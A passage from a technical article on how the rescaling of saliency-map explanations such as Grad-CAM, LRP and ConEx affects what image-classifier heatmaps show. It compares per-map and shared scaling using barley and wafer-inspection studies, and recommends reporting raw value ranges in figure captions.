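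Rescaling cannot correct faulty channel weights, as the digit results show. Grad-CAM's totals fell as the class score rose, and the shared scale strengthened this reversed relationship. Li and colleagues blame the averaging of gradients, which works poorly on these images because the digits sit in the centre. Using separate gradients instead of their average solved the problem, so the fault lay in the weights.

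### Choosing the reference

Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, compared four ways to scale an explanation for a photograph of a barley grain. Their networks detect a fungal infection and damaged husks. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and gives each pixel a positive or negative value, but the scaling problem is the same. They divided the explanation by its own maximum, by its own 99th percentile, by the maximum over a set of explanations, and by the 99th percentile over that set.

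They show the four pictures but don't measure the differences between them. An example with invented numbers illustrates the effects. A strong map has one outlying pixel at 50, a 99th percentile of 5 and a value of 2 on the diseased area. A weak map has a maximum of 1, a 99th percentile of 0.5 and a value of 0.2 on the same area. The 99th percentile of both maps together is 4.

| Divisor | Diseased area in the strong map | Diseased area in the weak map |
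|---|---|---|
| Own maximum | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Shared maximum | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Own 99th percentile | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shared 99th percentile | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Dividing each map by its own maximum makes the weak map's area look brighter than the strong map's, because the outlier dims the rest of the strong map. Dividing both maps by their shared maximum restores the true ratio of ten to one but leaves both areas almost invisible. Tětková and colleagues prefer dividing by the shared 99th percentile, which keeps the ratio and makes at least the strong area easy to see. However, all values above that percentile look the same.

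*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) scales all maps of a concept by one reference value. It also builds concept maps from weighted channels, but it finds its examples automatically by cutting out image regions that match a description such as "yellow beak". It averages the channel values of these examples, computes the concept map of that average and uses that map's peak $r$ as the reference. Each new map $M$ becomes $\min(1, M/r)$, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Weak positive values therefore stay above 0, whereas Visual-TCAV sets everything below its lower bound to 0.

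Averaging the examples first can make the reference too low. If two examples have the maps (10,0) and (0,10), their average is (5,5), so the reference is 5. New maps of (5,0) and (10,0) then both become (1,0), although the second is twice as strong. How often this happens depends on how much the concept's location varies between examples.

The reference affects the final explanation as well as the display, because ConEx combines several concept maps into one explanation, and a concept with a low reference value counts for more in the sum. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ConEx scored 59.11 on insertion and 8.49 on deletion, compared with 54.81 and 12.74 for Grad-CAM. None of the paper's four listed ablations isolates the division by $r$, so these results do not show whether the shared scale helped.

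### Dark maps and fixed blobs in wafer inspection

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) audits heatmaps for silicon-wafer classifiers. Each input is a 64×64-pixel map of the working and defective chips on a wafer, and the network assigns it to one of nine classes, such as a defect in the centre or no defect. In one example, a ResNet-18 with added attention modules correctly recognised a central defect, but the Grad-CAM map was almost uniformly dark. Jia and colleagues explain that the ReLU had left almost no positive values, and that min-max rescaling cannot recover a meaningful ranking from what remains.

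Min-max rescaling by the formula alone would stretch even a tiny difference to full brightness. A dark result therefore suggests that the map had the same value everywhere, or that its values were very small compared with a constant added to the denominator, as in ConEx. Jia and colleagues checked that the gradients were not zero and that they had used the class score, which makes a simple programming error less likely. DenseNet-121 also produced maps of zeros, mostly for wafers without defects.

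A viewer cannot tell from such a picture whether the network produced no evidence or the ReLU removed evidence against the class at every position. The minimum and maximum values before the ReLU would distinguish the two cases.

Other maps in the audit were bright in the wrong place. When Jia and colleagues scaled each ResNet map to its own range, nearly the same red blob appeared in the upper-left corner for all nine classes. In the usual overlays, the wafer's pattern showed through the blob and made the maps seem specific to each class. If the network kept the standard ResNet-18 layout, its final grid has only 2×2 positions, so min-max rescaling would turn the whole quadrant with the highest value red, even if that value was only slightly above the others.

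A shared scale would have shown whether that lead was large or negligible, but the maps still would not have located the defects. Their rank correlation with the defective chips averaged only 0.037 for the ResNet and 0.015 for the DenseNet, and neither kind of scaling changes the ranks.

### The case against shared scales

A shared scale requires a set of reference images, and the choice of images affects every later map. De Santis and colleagues mixed unrelated images into their concept examples and found that the upper bound fell slightly, which makes new maps brighter. A set with many images of the class gives a higher 90th percentile than one with few, so the same map would look weaker when scaled with the first set. With a shared maximum, one extreme image can set the scale for all the others.

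A shared scale also makes faint maps unreadable. If the scale runs to 100, a map that peaks at 2 appears uniformly blue. This correctly shows that the evidence is weak but hides where it is. This may affect uncertain and misclassified images most, and these are often the ones people want to examine. The problem also affects tests that multiply the image by the mask, because a faint map would hide nearly everything. Li and colleagues used the individually scaled maps for their tests of this kind.

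A shared scale preserves differences in strength between maps, but these differences have limited meaning. Softmax ignores any amount added equally to all class scores, and this amount can differ from image to image. A strong map for "dog" can also occur with a low probability of "dog" if the map for "wolf" is even stronger. Values on a shared scale are comparable between images when the network, layer and method are the same. Comparing two networks this way makes little sense, because the size of their channel values is partly arbitrary.

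Individual scaling is better for seeing where the evidence lies in a single image. Comparing images, or checking whether there is any evidence for a class at all, requires a shared scale. Tětková and colleagues ask whether the way of plotting can change the message a user receives, but they evaluate robustness, explanation quality and agreement with expert annotations, none of which shows how much the choice of scaling misleads readers. Elisha and colleagues' study with 58 participants does not show this either, because it compared complete explanation methods and did not isolate scaling.

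### What to print beside a heatmap

Most of the lost information would fit in a caption. If a figure states the raw minimum and maximum, a reader can undo min-max rescaling for any mask value $v$:

$$M = M_{\min} + v\,(M_{\max} - M_{\min})$$

In Schöttl's picture of the dog, a rescaled value of 0.5 corresponds to a raw value of 1.029 + 0.5×0.329, or about 1.19. Max rescaling is only partly reversible. A positive $v$ corresponds to a raw value of $v \cdot M_{\max}$, but $v=0$ means only that the raw value was 0 or below. The reader can then use the raw minimum to see how strong the hidden evidence against the class could be.

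For the toy network, a complete caption would contain the following:

| Information | Example | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity explained | Class score of 0.5, bias of 0 | Shows whether the map refers to a score or a probability |
| Raw minimum and maximum | −1 and 4, on a 2×2 grid | Restores the strength and the offset |
| Treatment of negatives | Set to 0 before rescaling | Shows what the darkest colour can mean |
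| Colour range | Blue is 0, red is 4 | Links each colour to a raw value |
| Source of the limits | This image alone | Shows whether colours are comparable between images |

If the limits come from a reference set, the caption should also describe the set and give the share of the map that lies outside the limits. If the software enlarges the map before rescaling it, the extremes should come from the enlarged version, or the formula may not recover the right values.

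A colour scale with a fixed midpoint can keep negative values visible. Tětková and colleagues use red for −1, white for 0 and green for 1, so irrelevant pixels stay white and evidence against the class appears red. Dividing the values by the largest absolute value, rather than using min-max rescaling, keeps zero white.

Such reporting takes little space. Schöttl's paper lists the raw extremes of both dog maps in a small table, and the figure caption gives the difference between the blue and red areas as 0.33 for ordinary training and 1.18 with the added penalty. The two pictures use the same colours, but readers can tell from the caption that the difference between red and blue is much larger in the second.
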